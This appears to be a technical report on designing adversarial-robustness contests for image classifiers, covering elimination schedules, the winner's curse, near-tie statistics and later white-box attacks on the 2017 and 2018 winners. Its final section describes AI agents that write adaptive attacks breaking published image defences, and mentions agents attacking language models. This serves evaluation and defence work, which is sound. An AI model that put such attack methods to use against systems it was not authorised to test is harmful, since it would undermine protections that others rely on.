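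They prove a bound like the one for sequential halving, but with much larger constants. For 100 models and 100 attacks, a 95% guarantee would require at least 29 million pair-images if no gap were more than three times the spread of the results. That is almost 15 times as many as testing every pair on 200 images would require. Their setting also differs from a contest because each reply belongs to one move, while an attack runs against every model. An organiser could imitate their setting by dropping individual pairings, for example by still running attack c against model 1 but no longer against models 2 and 3.

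The algorithm in *Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games* (Maiti, Boczar and colleagues, 2023) searches rows and columns together for a cell that is the lowest in its row and the highest in its column, so that neither side would gain by switching. It needs close to the minimum number of tests, but only works if such a cell exists. The table above has none, because no row's lowest value (0.5, 2 and 1.5) is also a column's highest (3, 3 and 6).

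### Remedies and their cost

The 2018 schedule with rounds of 10, 20, 40 and 200 images requires 195,000 pair-images for 100 models and 100 attacks. These are the approximate costs of some ways to make it more reliable:

| Remedy | Extra pair-images | Reduces errors of chance | Stops model 1 from winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use 20 images in the first round | 100,000 | Yes | No |
| Give the 20 models and 20 attacks nearest the first cut ten more images | 36,000 | Yes | No |
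| Skip the cut to ten and test the last 25 on 200 images | 80,000 | Yes | No |
| Drop only submissions whose confidence interval is beyond the first cut | 119,000 | Yes | No |
| Keep attacks that are the best against some surviving model | 40,000 if this keeps ten more | No | Yes |
| Eliminate models first and keep all attacks | 305,000 | Only for attacks | Yes |
| Test the ten finalists against the 90 dropped attacks on 20 images | 18,000 | No | Yes, if model 2 is also a finalist |

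Testing on twice as many images in the first round reduces the fifth-best model's risk of missing the last round only from 33% to 30%, because most of that risk comes from the third cut. Skipping the third cut reduces the risk to 13% and takes less computation.

Retesting only the submissions nearest the first cut takes even less testing. When chance drops a model whose true score is 0.5σ above the cut, the model would get a retest about half the time. *Box Thirding* (Hwang and Park, 2026) handles close cases in a similar way. It compares three candidates at a time, gives the best more tests, drops the worst, and holds the middle one for a later comparison.

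An organiser can wait for strong evidence before dropping a submission. If a model is tested on ten images, the second-smallest and second-largest distances form a 98% confidence interval for its median distance, whatever the shape of the distribution. The organiser drops the model only if the whole interval is below the cut. Wang and colleagues use the same principle in Continuous Rejects, which drops a candidate when its gap to the others passes a threshold that changes as results come in.

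But ten images rarely provide strong evidence. With normal 95% intervals, the first round would eliminate only about eight of the 100 invented models. If attacks are eliminated at the same rate, the second round has 92 of each instead of 50, which more than triples the computation it needs. Confidence intervals also don't protect specialists like attack c, because its median really is the worst and more data would only confirm that.

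A rule that keeps the best attack against each model would save specialised attacks such as attack c, which is the best against model 1. The organiser should apply this rule only to models that survive elimination. Otherwise a team could save a weak attack by submitting a bad model with a flaw that only that attack exploits.

The rule can still miss an attack that is never the best overall but finds the smallest change on some images. A better test, which needs no new matches, is to remove each attack from the existing results and see whether any surviving model's score rises noticeably. The organiser has to remove attacks one at a time and recalculate after each removal. If attack c had an exact copy, removing either one alone would change nothing, but removing both would let model 1 win.

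The organiser can eliminate one side at a time. If all 100 attacks stay in while the organiser reduces the models from 100 to 10, every model faces the same attacks at every stage, so model 1 can't benefit from the loss of attack c. This uses 500,000 pair-images in total, about 2.6 times as many as the original schedule but a quarter of a full evaluation. The organiser can then rank the attacks on their results against the ten remaining models.

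A version that takes less compute would look for dangerous opponents without running all of them in full. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026) do this in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, for contests where all the candidates play each other and one of them can beat every rival. Their method searches for a strong opponent for each remaining candidate among all entrants, including those already dropped. It also drops only the worst eighth in each round, so getting from 100 to 10 takes 15 rounds instead of three. They acknowledge that searching the whole field makes the choice of opponent less certain.

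**Testing finalists against dropped attacks** is the easiest way to catch a specialist. Model 1 would reach the final, but its score would fall back to 0.5 when it was tested against attack c again. The organiser already has some of these results, since every finalist faced every attack on ten images in the first round. A fall from 3 to 0.5 would be obvious in them.

This check comes too late if model 2 has already lost its place to model 1. An organiser should therefore keep several finalists and save the eliminated models' results. *Halve-Then-Greedy* describes a version of sequential halving in which an eliminated candidate gets no more tests but can still be the final choice. A contest could likewise recall an eliminated model if the finalists prove fragile, but it would need to run the matches that model missed before comparing it with them.

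For a refresh round, the best use of compute is probably to skip the cut to ten, test the last 25 models and 25 attacks on all 200 images, and then run the ten best models against the 75 dropped attacks on 20 images. This requires 290,000 pair-images, about a seventh of a full evaluation. If a dropped attack does serious damage to one of the ten models, running it against all ten on all 200 images adds at most 2,000 pair-images.

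## Choosing the winners without bias

Even if every strong submission reaches the final, luck can decide which one comes first. The winning score also tends to exceed the winner's true performance, a bias known as the winner's curse. Organisers need one set of data to choose the winner and another to estimate the performance they announce.

### How much luck the best score contains

Suppose 100 models all have a true accuracy of 50%, and each is tested on 200 images. Their scores scatter around 50% with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the chance that no score is more than *z* standard errors too high is Φ(*z*)^100, where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution below *z*. This chance is one half at *z* = 2.46. On average, the best score is 2.51 standard errors too high.

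The table gives the average excess in percentage points for different numbers of equally good models:

| Models | Excess in standard errors | 200 images | 500 images | 5,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 5.4 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.9 | 5.6 | 1.8 |

Testing every model on the same images cancels some of this luck. If the models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the excess for 100 models on 200 images falls from 8.9 points to 6.3.

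The winner's curse is also weaker when the entries' true success rates are further apart. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) simulated two programs on 500 pass-or-fail tasks. With true success rates of 50% and 50.5%, the worse program came first 43% of the time, and the winning score was on average about 1.2 points too high. With rates of 50% and 60%, it was on average less than 0.01 points too high.

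If every finalist takes the same test, the one with the highest score is still the best guess at the strongest entry and should still win the prize. However, its announced performance needs correcting. The simplest way is to announce beforehand that the winner will be run once more on new images, without affecting the prizes, and then publish that result. With ten attacks and 500 new images, this takes 5,000 pair-images, or up to 2.3 GPU-days at the 2018 limits.

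### Why eliminated submissions look worse than they are

Staged elimination also biases the scores. Suppose a model labels half of all altered images correctly, and the organiser tests it on one image. If it gets the image wrong, it is eliminated with a score of 0%. If it gets the image right, it is tested on a second image and finishes with 50% or 100%. Over many such contests, its score averages 37.5% overall and 75% when it gets the first image right, although its true accuracy is 50%.

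Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020) proved in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits* that sequential halving, the standard elimination method, always biases average scores in these directions. They imagine that all the results a candidate could get are written in a table beforehand. Raising one of these results can lengthen the candidate's stay in the contest but never shorten it. If the candidate stays longer, it collects more results, so each one has less weight in its average. High results therefore count for less than low ones, which pulls the average down. This holds for every candidate before anyone knows the outcome, and also for eliminated candidates.

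The winning classifier's average is biased upwards because high results made it more likely to win. This bias remains even though a winner always completes every round, which fixes its number of results. For attacks, a smaller distance is better, so the winner's average distance is biased downwards and an eliminated attack's is biased upwards.

The proof covers averages, but the 2018 challenge used medians, which Shin and colleagues leave as an open problem. In their simulation of a related procedure, which stops testing once a result looks good enough, the medians were off by about as much as the averages.

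An organiser should therefore not publish the scores of eliminated submissions next to those of the finalists. It is more honest to list the round in which each submission was eliminated.

### Which results may count

| Results | Use in the final ranking | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard scores | None | Entrants have tuned their programs to the validation images |
| Earlier elimination rounds | None | Finalists got through partly by luck on these images |
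| Last round, on unused images | All of it | Every finalist faces the same images and opponents |
| Extra run of the winner | None, but published as its performance | Nobody used these images to choose the winner |

Leaving the earlier rounds out of the final score loses little precision. Under a schedule of 10, 20 and 40 images, the finalists have already been tested on 70, but adding these to a final on 500 images would reduce the standard error by only 6%. It would also tend to favor models that were close to the cuts, because they probably needed some luck to survive, while a model far above every cut would have survived anyway, so its early results are hardly inflated. If a model's accuracy on the 70 images was 8 points too high, including them would raise its final score by about 1 point.

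The 2017 contest avoided most of these problems because Kurakin and colleagues eliminated no one and chose the winners using secret images that were not in any public dataset.

### The 2018 final round

Submissions to the Adversarial Vision Challenge closed on 1 November 2018, and the organisers announced the results eight days later. Brendel and colleagues write that they scored the final on 500 secret images that no earlier round had used. Only teams that released their code as open source were eligible.

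They describe the final in two ways that seem to conflict. When explaining the scores, they write that the final "pitted all models against all attacks", which let them identify the top five reliably. When describing the procedure, they write that the final worked in the same way as the refresh rounds, where most model-attack pairs were tested on only ten images. Both statements can be true if the first refers to the opening round.

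The cost also suggests that they used elimination. With 100 models and 100 attacks, a full evaluation on 500 images would take up to 2,300 GPU-days, which at $0.90 per GPU-hour would use about $50,000 of the $65,000 donation. Finishing in nine days would require about 260 GPUs, compared with about 11 for elimination.

Two refresh rounds and a previously unused final set would need 900 test images, but the organisers' report gives only 600. If the refresh rounds used different images, at least 300 of the final images must have appeared before.

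A likely explanation is that the report combines an old description of the rounds with a newer image count. Brendel and colleagues planned for more than enough images in their proposal, and the later report repeats the proposal's description of the rounds almost word for word. The organisers may have collected fewer images than planned without revising that description, or 600 may be wrong.

Reusing images would probably have done limited damage, because entrants never saw them and learned little more from the refresh rounds than which submissions had reached the top five. But some luck would have carried over to the final. If a model's accuracy was 3 points too high on 300 images reused from the two refresh rounds, and its author submitted the same model again, those images would raise its final score by 1.8 points. Organisers can show whether images were reused by publishing a list of those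 used in each round after the contest.

### How the final opponents can favour an entry

A finalist's score also depends on which opponents count. Suppose models M and N score 1.9 and 1.8 against the four best attacks, and two further attacks are almost tied for fifth place. The first lowers M's score to 1.5 and doesn't affect N's, while the second lowers N's score to 1.4 and doesn't affect M's. If the first attack takes fifth place, N wins by 1.8 to 1.5. If the second takes it, M wins by 1.9 to 1.4. Chance results on a few images in the attack track then determine which model wins the prize in the model track.

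An organiser can avoid this by scoring the models against all ten attacks in the last round. M then wins by 1.5 to 1.4. This takes no extra computing, because the organiser has already tested all ten models against all ten attacks on every image.

Reusing the panel from the last refresh in the final would be worse. Teams would have had about five weeks to tune their models to those five attacks, so the final would favour the teams that had tuned most.

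The rules must also state which attacks can serve as opponents. The 2018 organisers' formula for models uses the five best attacks from both attack tracks, but the rules on AIcrowd's page for the model track mention only untargeted attacks.

### Which submission represents a team

A team may have made dozens of submissions by the deadline. The 2018 proposal counted only each team's newest submission in each large evaluation. This rule is easy to apply, and a team that prefers an older version can submit it again. But a bug in a last-minute change could waste months of work.

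The organiser could instead take each team's highest score on the leaderboard. This protects teams from late mistakes but tends to pick their luckiest version. Suppose a team has 20 versions whose true accuracies differ by about 1 percentage point, and each measured score has an independent error of 3.5 points. On average, the version with the best score will appear 6.8 points better than the team's typical version but will be only 0.5 points better. In practice, versions of one program tested on the same images share much of their error, so the gap between apparent and true advantage would be smaller.

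With nomination, each team chooses which of its submissions counts. It can use its own tests, which may show that an older version does slightly worse on the leaderboard but much better on new images. Dong and colleagues let each finalist at CVPR 2021 choose two submissions. If the better of the two counts, a team with two equally good but very different programs gains about half a standard error over a team with one. A second submission also increases the computing needed for the final, to four times as much if both models and attacks get two places.

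The best rule is probably to have each team nominate one submission, and to use its newest if it doesn't choose. Teams have to nominate before the organisers run anything on the final images.

### Near-ties

The CVPR 2021 contest ended with six attacks within 0.22 percentage points of each other:

| Place | Team | Second stage | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | green hand | 50.93% | 51.104% |
| 2 | UM-SIAT | 50.65% | 50.961% |
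| 3 | S3L | 50.56% | 50.955% |
| 4 | BorderLine | 50.69% | 50.895% |
| 5 | Kanra | 50.65% | 50.888% |
| 6 | BalaBala2020 | 50.55% | 50.887% |

Each final score is an average over 15 models and 10,000 images, or 150,000 model-image pairs, so second and third place are nine pairs apart. Both stages used the same 15 models, yet BorderLine dropped from second to fourth and S3L rose from fifth to third. Some teams may also have changed their attacks between stages.

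Dong and colleagues also reused images in the final scoring, which covered the whole CIFAR-10 test set, including the 1,000 images used for the earlier leaderboards. If tuning had helped an attack fool each CIFAR-10 model on one more of those images, its final score would have risen by 0.009 points, which is more than the gap between second and third place.

To judge a small lead, an organiser should compare the two programs image by image. Suppose that two models face the same attack on 500 images, with these results:

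| | V correct | V wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **U correct** | 240 | 20 |
| **U wrong** | 10 | 230 |

U scores 52% and V scores 50%. If they had been tested on separate sets of images, the standard error of the difference would be 3.2 points, and a lead of 2 points would mean very little. But the 470 images on which they agree can't favour either model. Only the 30 disagreements matter:

standard error of the lead, in images ≈ √(20 + 10) ≈ 5.5

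This equals 1.1 percentage points, so the paired comparison is almost three times as precise. U's lead of ten images is 1.8 standard errors. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 30 tosses split 20 to 10 or more unevenly about 10% of the time. U is probably better, but the evidence is weak.

The same calculation can be applied roughly to the CVPR results, although Dong and colleagues do not report how often the attacks disagreed. UM-SIAT's lead of nine pair-images over S3L would reach two standard errors only if their attacks disagreed on no more than about 20 of the 150,000, which is hardly plausible for two different methods. The winner's lead over UM-SIAT is about 215 pair-images, which is more than two standard errors unless their attacks disagreed on over 11,000. First place therefore looks fairly secure, while second and third are practically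 tied.

This treats pair-images as independent, but they aren't, because an image that favours one attack on one model may favour it on others too. A careful organiser would first add up each image's results over all the models. In the 2017 targeted attack track, for example, second and third place differed by 391 successes out of 525,000. That lead would be two standard errors only if, on a typical image, the number of models fooled, out of 105, differed between the two attacks by no more than about three.

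### Rank intervals and tiers

With ten finalists there are 45 possible pairs, and medians don't reduce to counts of disagreements. A bootstrap handles all of this together. It repeatedly draws random samples from the final images to see how easily the ranking changes. Xu and colleagues recommend a version of it for leaderboards of language models, which would work like this in a robustness contest:

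1. Draw a random sample of the images with replacement, keeping every finalist's results on each image drawn.
2. Recalculate all the scores and rank the finalists.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and count how often each finalist takes each place.
4. Give each finalist a range of places that covers at least 80% of the repetitions.
5. Start a tier with the leader, and add the next finalist for as long as all the ranges in the tier have at least one place in common.

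Each sample draws *N*^0.9 images from the full set of *N*, or 268 from 500. An ordinary bootstrap draws *N* images, and it works badly for ties because it treats small chance differences in the original scores as real. Smaller samples are noisier, which hides these differences.

The program also uses these samples to estimate the winner's curse. For each sample, it takes the finalist with the highest score in that sample and subtracts that finalist's score on the full set. It then averages these differences and multiplies the average by the square root of the sample size divided by *N*.

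Xu and colleagues applied the method to the results of 173 AI systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks. Two systems had tied for first at 79.2%. The method lowered both scores to 78.3%, gave each system a rank range of first to sixth, and placed 13 systems in the top tier. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than the 0.9-point correction.

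The correction was tested by splitting the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half, choosing the leader on one half and checking its score on the other. It reduced the average error from 2.4 points to 0.7. But the method can overcorrect when there is a clear winner. In the simulation with true rates of 50% and 60%, it subtracted about 0.2 points although there was almost nothing to correct. It also can't detect overfitting, so the final images still have to be new.

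For a contest scored like the 2018 challenge, the organiser should choose the panel of opponents again in each sample so that the ranges include the uncertainty about who belongs on the panel. The theory covers average scores, so the result is only approximate for medians.

The size of the tiers depends on the chosen level. Raising it from 80% to 95% expands the top tier on SWE-bench Verified from 13 systems to 24. An organiser who wants to award prizes by tier must fix the level before seeing the results.

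### A critical-difference diagram

Another way to show near-ties is a critical-difference diagram, which places entrants along a line by their average rank over many test cases and joins those whose ranks don't differ significantly. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues, 2026) includes one for a European Space Agency contest in which teams had to reconstruct hidden patterns, called triggers, that made models of spacecraft data give false forecasts. The diagram showed significant differences among the top five of 217 teams but not among those in sixth to twelfth place.

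Kotowski and colleagues overstate their result when they call the order of the top five "indisputable". Their diagram treats 6,750 data points as separate test cases, but these come from only 30 triggers, with 225 points each. A team that misjudges the shape of a trigger will be wrong at many neighbouring points. Under the usual test for such diagrams, the average ranks of two of the 14 teams must differ by at least 0.24 to be significantly different if there are 6,750 independent cases, and by at least 3.6 if there are 30. The true threshold lies somewhere between, and an analysis by trigger would have been safer. An organiser who counted pair-images instead of images would make the same mistake.

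### Sharing or deciding a close prize

If two entrants tie for second place, the organiser can combine the second and third prizes and split them equally. With prizes of $2,000 and $1,000, each would get $1,500. This works less well for a tier of 13 entrants. A team could also collect two shares by entering a near-copy of its program under another name.

Giving equal prizes to a larger group only moves the problem to the cutoff. AIcrowd's computing credits went to the top 20 teams in each track, so the order within that group did not affect who received them, but a near-tie between 20th and 21st place did.

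The organiser can also test the tied entries on more images. If U and V continued to disagree at the same rate on another 500 images, U's lead would grow from 1.8 to 2.6 standard errors. With ten attacks, this would take 10,000 pair-images, or up to 4.6 GPU-days. Two equally good models might stay tied however many images are used, so the rules should set a maximum, after which the entrants share the prize.

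### Eligibility checks after scoring

The CVPR 2026 contest on driving systems required every team to submit a technical report describing its method. The teams in third and seventh place missed the deadline. Zhang and colleagues removed both from the final ranking, so third place went to a team with 71.19 points instead of one with 72.32.

Requiring a report or published code lets others learn from the winners and look for rule violations. But if organisers set or interpret the requirements after seeing the scores, they can affect who wins, even without meaning to. They should publish the requirements, the deadline and any period for late corrections before the contest starts. Checking eligibility before the final is better still, because nobody yet knows who would benefit from a disqualification. The 2018 rules implied this order by requiring code release for "the final scoring".

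Removing a team is more complicated when models and attacks compete against each other. In the invented results used earlier to compare scoring formulas, only attack 3 finds small changes that fool model X. Under the 2018 formula, model Y beats X by 1.7 to 0.6. If the organiser deleted attack 3 because its team forgot to send in a report, and then recalculated the scores, X would beat Y by 3.0 to 1.8 and win the model prize instead.

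If a team doesn't submit its report, the organiser should take it out of the prize ranking but keep its attack as an opponent, because the missing report doesn't change how well the attack fools a model. Similarly, the 2018 rules allowed the organisers' colleagues at Google Brain and the Bethge lab in Tübingen to take part but not to win prizes. But if an attack broke the rules of the match, for example by exceeding its query limit through a bug, its results are invalid, and the organiser has to remove them and recalculate the scores.

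The rules should also forbid teams from withdrawing a submission after the deadline. Otherwise the owner of both model X and attack 3 could wait for the results, withdraw the attack and win the model track.

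## What a winning score says about robustness

A model's winning score measures how it did against the attacks other teams entered, with the access and time the rules allowed. An attacker outside the contest may have the model's weights, months to study it, or a method nobody had thought of before the deadline. Stronger attacks can only lower the measured accuracy, so a contest score is at best an upper limit on robustness. Researchers have since tested the winning methods of 2017 and 2018 with stronger attacks, and the 2018 winner's method was much more robust than the 2017 winner's.

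### The 2018 winners under white-box attack

The three winning models of the Adversarial Vision Challenge withstood both the first panel of attacks and the five winning untargeted attacks much better than two baselines, an ordinary ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 with a form of adversarial training. When Brendel and colleagues ran four gradient-based attacks on all five models with full white-box access, the winners kept only a small part of their lead.

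The winning attacks had access only to labels, but they came much closer to the white-box results than the baseline attacks did. Contest scores therefore became more realistic as the attacks improved. But the white-box results are also upper limits on robustness, because the four white-box attacks were general methods that nobody had adapted to the winning models.

### What happened to the 2017 winners

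TSAIL's winning 2017 model used a guided denoiser, a neural network designed to remove adversarial changes from a picture before it reaches a classifier. TSAIL trained the denoiser to make the classifier respond to the cleaned picture as it would to the original. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the team trained on 14 kinds of attack and averaged the outputs of four classifiers, each with its own denoiser.

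Two groups broke the defense within months. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) reports results from repeating the designers' own test, which computed the attack on the classifier without its denoiser. The defended model kept 75% accuracy on ImageNet with changes of up to 2 steps on the 0–255 scale, half the smallest limit in the contest. Accuracy fell to 0% when the attack used gradients through both the denoiser and the classifier. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) also reports 0% accuracy, with changes of up to 4 steps. The attack was unmodified projected gradient descent, a standard method that repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that increases the classifier's error. It could also make the model give any label the attacker chose.

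The runner-up resized and padded each picture at random. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) reports 94.3% accuracy for one version under a single-step attack that ignored the randomisation. The team also tried an attack on 21 fixed patterns of resizing and padding, but dismissed a broader one as "computationally impossible". Both groups of critics carried out such an attack by averaging the gradient over random samples of the patterns. Uesato and colleagues reduced accuracy from 36% to about 1% with changes of up to 2 steps. Athalye and colleagues reduced it from 32.8% to 0% with changes of up to 8 steps, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the model all ten times they tried it.

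These tests don't show exactly how the contest entries would have done. Uesato and colleagues tested each idea separately, whereas the runner-up combined randomisation with adversarial training, which may have given some real protection. Averaging four denoised classifiers probably wouldn't have protected TSAIL's entry, because an attacker can calculate the gradient of the average as easily as that of a single classifier.

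The tests do not contradict the contest result. Sharma and colleagues accept that both methods fail under white-box attack, but say the contest showed that the methods resisted the transfer attacks of the time. By 2018, however, they had a transfer attack that fooled the 2017 winner on every development image, though it could change each image by twice as much as the 2017 rules allowed.

Athalye and Carlini argue that security against attackers who don't know about a defence is of little use, because any serious attacker would consider that a defence might exist. In their experience, defences that fail under white-box attack also tend to fail when the attacker can't see the weights.

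### Why TRADES lasted

All three winning teams of 2018 relied on adversarial training, which teaches the classifier itself to label altered pictures correctly. One reason may be that attacks could now query each model and find changes that its preprocessing didn't remove. Another may be that the papers breaking the 2017 methods had already appeared when the contest opened in July.

The first-placed team, Petuum-CMU, used a method called TRADES. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by dividing a model's errors under attack into two parts: pictures that it gets wrong anyway, and pictures that it gets right but that a small change can push over the boundary to another label. The training method has a term for each:

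training loss = error on the original picture + (1/λ) × largest difference between the model's outputs for the original and for any altered picture within the limit

A smaller λ puts more weight on robustness and less on ordinary accuracy. Zhang and colleagues report that their entry beat the runner-up by 11.41% in mean L2 distance, although the contest ranked models by median distance.

They also tested the method under white-box attack on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to about 8 steps, and measured 57% accuracy. RobustBench now lists it at 53.1% after testing with AutoAttack. The later attacks therefore took away about 4 percentage points, compared with everything or nearly everything for the 2017 methods:

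| Method | Contest result | Test | Accuracy under the designers' kind of attack | Accuracy under a stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided denoiser | First in 2017 | ImageNet, 2 steps | 75% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Second in 2017 | ImageNet, 2 steps | 36% | About 1% |
| Random resizing and padding | Second in 2017 | ImageNet, 8 steps | 32.8% | 0% |
| TRADES | First in 2018 | CIFAR-10, 8 steps | 57% | 53.1% |

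The TRADES figures are for a single network on CIFAR-10, while the contest entry averaged three networks on larger images, so the figures are evidence about the method but not about that particular entry.

Uesato and colleagues call the gap between a model's measured and true robustness its obscurity to the attack. Nobody can calculate true robustness for large networks, but a stronger attack can establish a minimum size for the gap. The researchers tested a model from an older form of adversarial training, which had 47% accuracy under a gradient-based attack. On only 0.2% of the images, that attack failed and a gradient-free search succeeded. This suggests that the model's measured robustness wasn't just due to obscured gradients, though a better attack might still exist.

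TRADES, the contest's winning method, is now well behind the best models. It ranks 67th on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, where the leader has 73.7% accuracy under attack. But the older form of adversarial training scores only 44.0% with the same network design, so TRADES was a real advance at the time.

### Why outside attackers can miss a weakness

Kurakin and colleagues favor contests because independent teams may find an attack that the designer didn't anticipate, though they admit that the result is "not as conclusive as a theoretical proof". Brendel and colleagues compare contests to cryptography, where people trust a system because it has survived attacks designed specifically against it.

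The 2017 contest gave entrants little reason to design an attack specifically against TSAIL's winning model. Attacks were scored against 105 models, so fooling TSAIL's on every image would add less than one percentage point to an attack's score. Entrants also couldn't see or query the model, whereas Athalye and Carlini could see it and set out specifically to break it. TSAIL's low worst-case score was a sign that its model might be vulnerable, but it didn't affect the ranking.

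The 2018 scoring gave attackers a stronger incentive, because each of the five panel models accounted for a fifth of the distances in an attack's score. But attackers still didn't have the models' weights. If the organiser published the winning model and offered a standing prize for breaking it, attackers would have both its weights and an incentive to attack it.

### What a fixed suite adds

AutoAttack gives every model a white-box test and doesn't need contest entrants to supply the attacks. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists its four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step sizes and use different measures of error. The third, FAB, looks for the nearest point where the label changes, and the fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches at random and uses no gradients. A model gets credit for an image only if it withstands all four, as under the all-or-nothing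 rule of CAAD 2018. When AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defences, they often found accuracy more than 10 percentage points below the published figure.

These are the leading RobustBench results for changes of up to 8 steps, on collections of small photographs:

| Collection | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under the best known attack | Year of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
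| CIFAR-10, ten categories | 93.7% | 73.7% | 2024 |
| CIFAR-100, a hundred categories | 75.2% | 42.7% | 2023 |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks the same two models first. According to *VanillaBench*, none of the 98 robust models on the CIFAR-10 list is newer than 2024. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting their models.

A fixed suite is weakest on defences that interfere with its particular methods. RobustBench lists the lowest accuracy that anyone has found as well as the AutoAttack result, and the two sometimes disagree about whether a defence helps at all. In each row below, somebody added a component to an existing robust model:

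| Addition and collection | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known attack | Original model, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the leading model, CIFAR-10 | 75.3% | 73.1% | 73.7% |
| MeanSparse on another model, CIFAR-10 | 72.1% | 68.9% | 71.1% |
| MeanSparse on the leading model, CIFAR-100 | 44.8% | 42.3% | 42.7% |
| Stable neural ODE, CIFAR-10 | 71.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |

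All four additions seem to improve robustness when AutoAttack is the only attack used, and MeanSparse would then lead both lists. But the four modified models do slightly worse than the originals under the best known attacks.

MeanSparse simplifies a trained model's internal signals, which makes its gradients less useful. The attack that exposed its weakness replaces this step with a smooth approximation when calculating gradients, a technique Athalye and colleagues introduced in 2018. A transfer attack defeated the neural ODE model using adversarial images made on the original model. A contest with many independent attacks might well have included one of these attacks, since transfer attacks were the main method in 2017.

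RobustBench's maintainers invite outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks, partly to stop designers from fitting defences to AutoAttack, according to their project description as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms. AutoAttack also displays a warning when its result may overstate a model's robustness.

Each list also covers only one norm and one size of change. *Auto-ART* describes a separate benchmark of 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths, in which worst-case accuracy was below that of random guessing.

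Contests and fixed suites therefore make up for some of each other's weaknesses. An organiser could run AutoAttack on the ten finalists for little money if their teams supply versions with usable gradients. If a finalist does much worse under AutoAttack than under the contest's attacks, its contest score probably depended on its weights being hidden. If it does much better, gradient masking is the likely reason.

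### AI agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. AI agents, language models that write and run code on their own, can now do part of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 51 implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. The agent received the defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it could change each image. It succeeded if its altered images cut the model's accuracy to less than half.

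The agent worked in four steps, and the researchers recorded how many of the 51 published defences Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through at each:

| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the model on an image in a standard format | 31 |
| Calculate usable gradients | 22 |
| Carry out a single-step attack | 13 |
| Break the defence with repeated steps | 11 |

In the final version of the paper, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences, and that several agents together broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the simplified ones.

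Many of the failures were unrelated to robustness. Of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 40 failures, 29 came before it had gradients to use in an attack. No agent in the first version broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. A contest already requires models to accept images in a standard format, which would remove the obstacle that stopped the agent on 20 defences, so agents should find contest entries easier to attack than typical research code.

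Current agents would probably do much better than those of 2025, though the evidence comes from two papers that did not test image classifiers. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) describes Claude Mythos Preview as a "step-change" in turning software flaws into working attacks. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents improved on published attacks against language models, and argues that no new defence is credible unless it survives attacks developed this way.

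Even the 2025 agents cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, and they took 24 to 56 hours to work through all 75 on one graphics processor. At those rates, attacking 100 contest models would cost at most $374 in model fees and take about three days. An organiser could add the resulting attacks to the opening panel so that models face some attacks designed specifically for them from the first week.

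Entrants will use agents too, which could make the attack pool less varied. If 50 teams ask the same AI system for an attack, many of the results may be near-copies. A scoring formula that ignores copies keeps them from distorting the models' scores, but the models still go untested against any kind of attack that no team or agent thought of.

Agents would be most useful after the final, when the organiser can give them the winning models' code and weights and publish the results next to the contest scores. A failed attack means little unless the agent is known to be capable, so the organiser should also give it some models with known weaknesses. The guided denoiser would be a good choice, because Athalye and Carlini broke it with a standard attack eight years ago. If an agent can't break it, the agent's failure to break the new winner is no evidence that the winner is robust.
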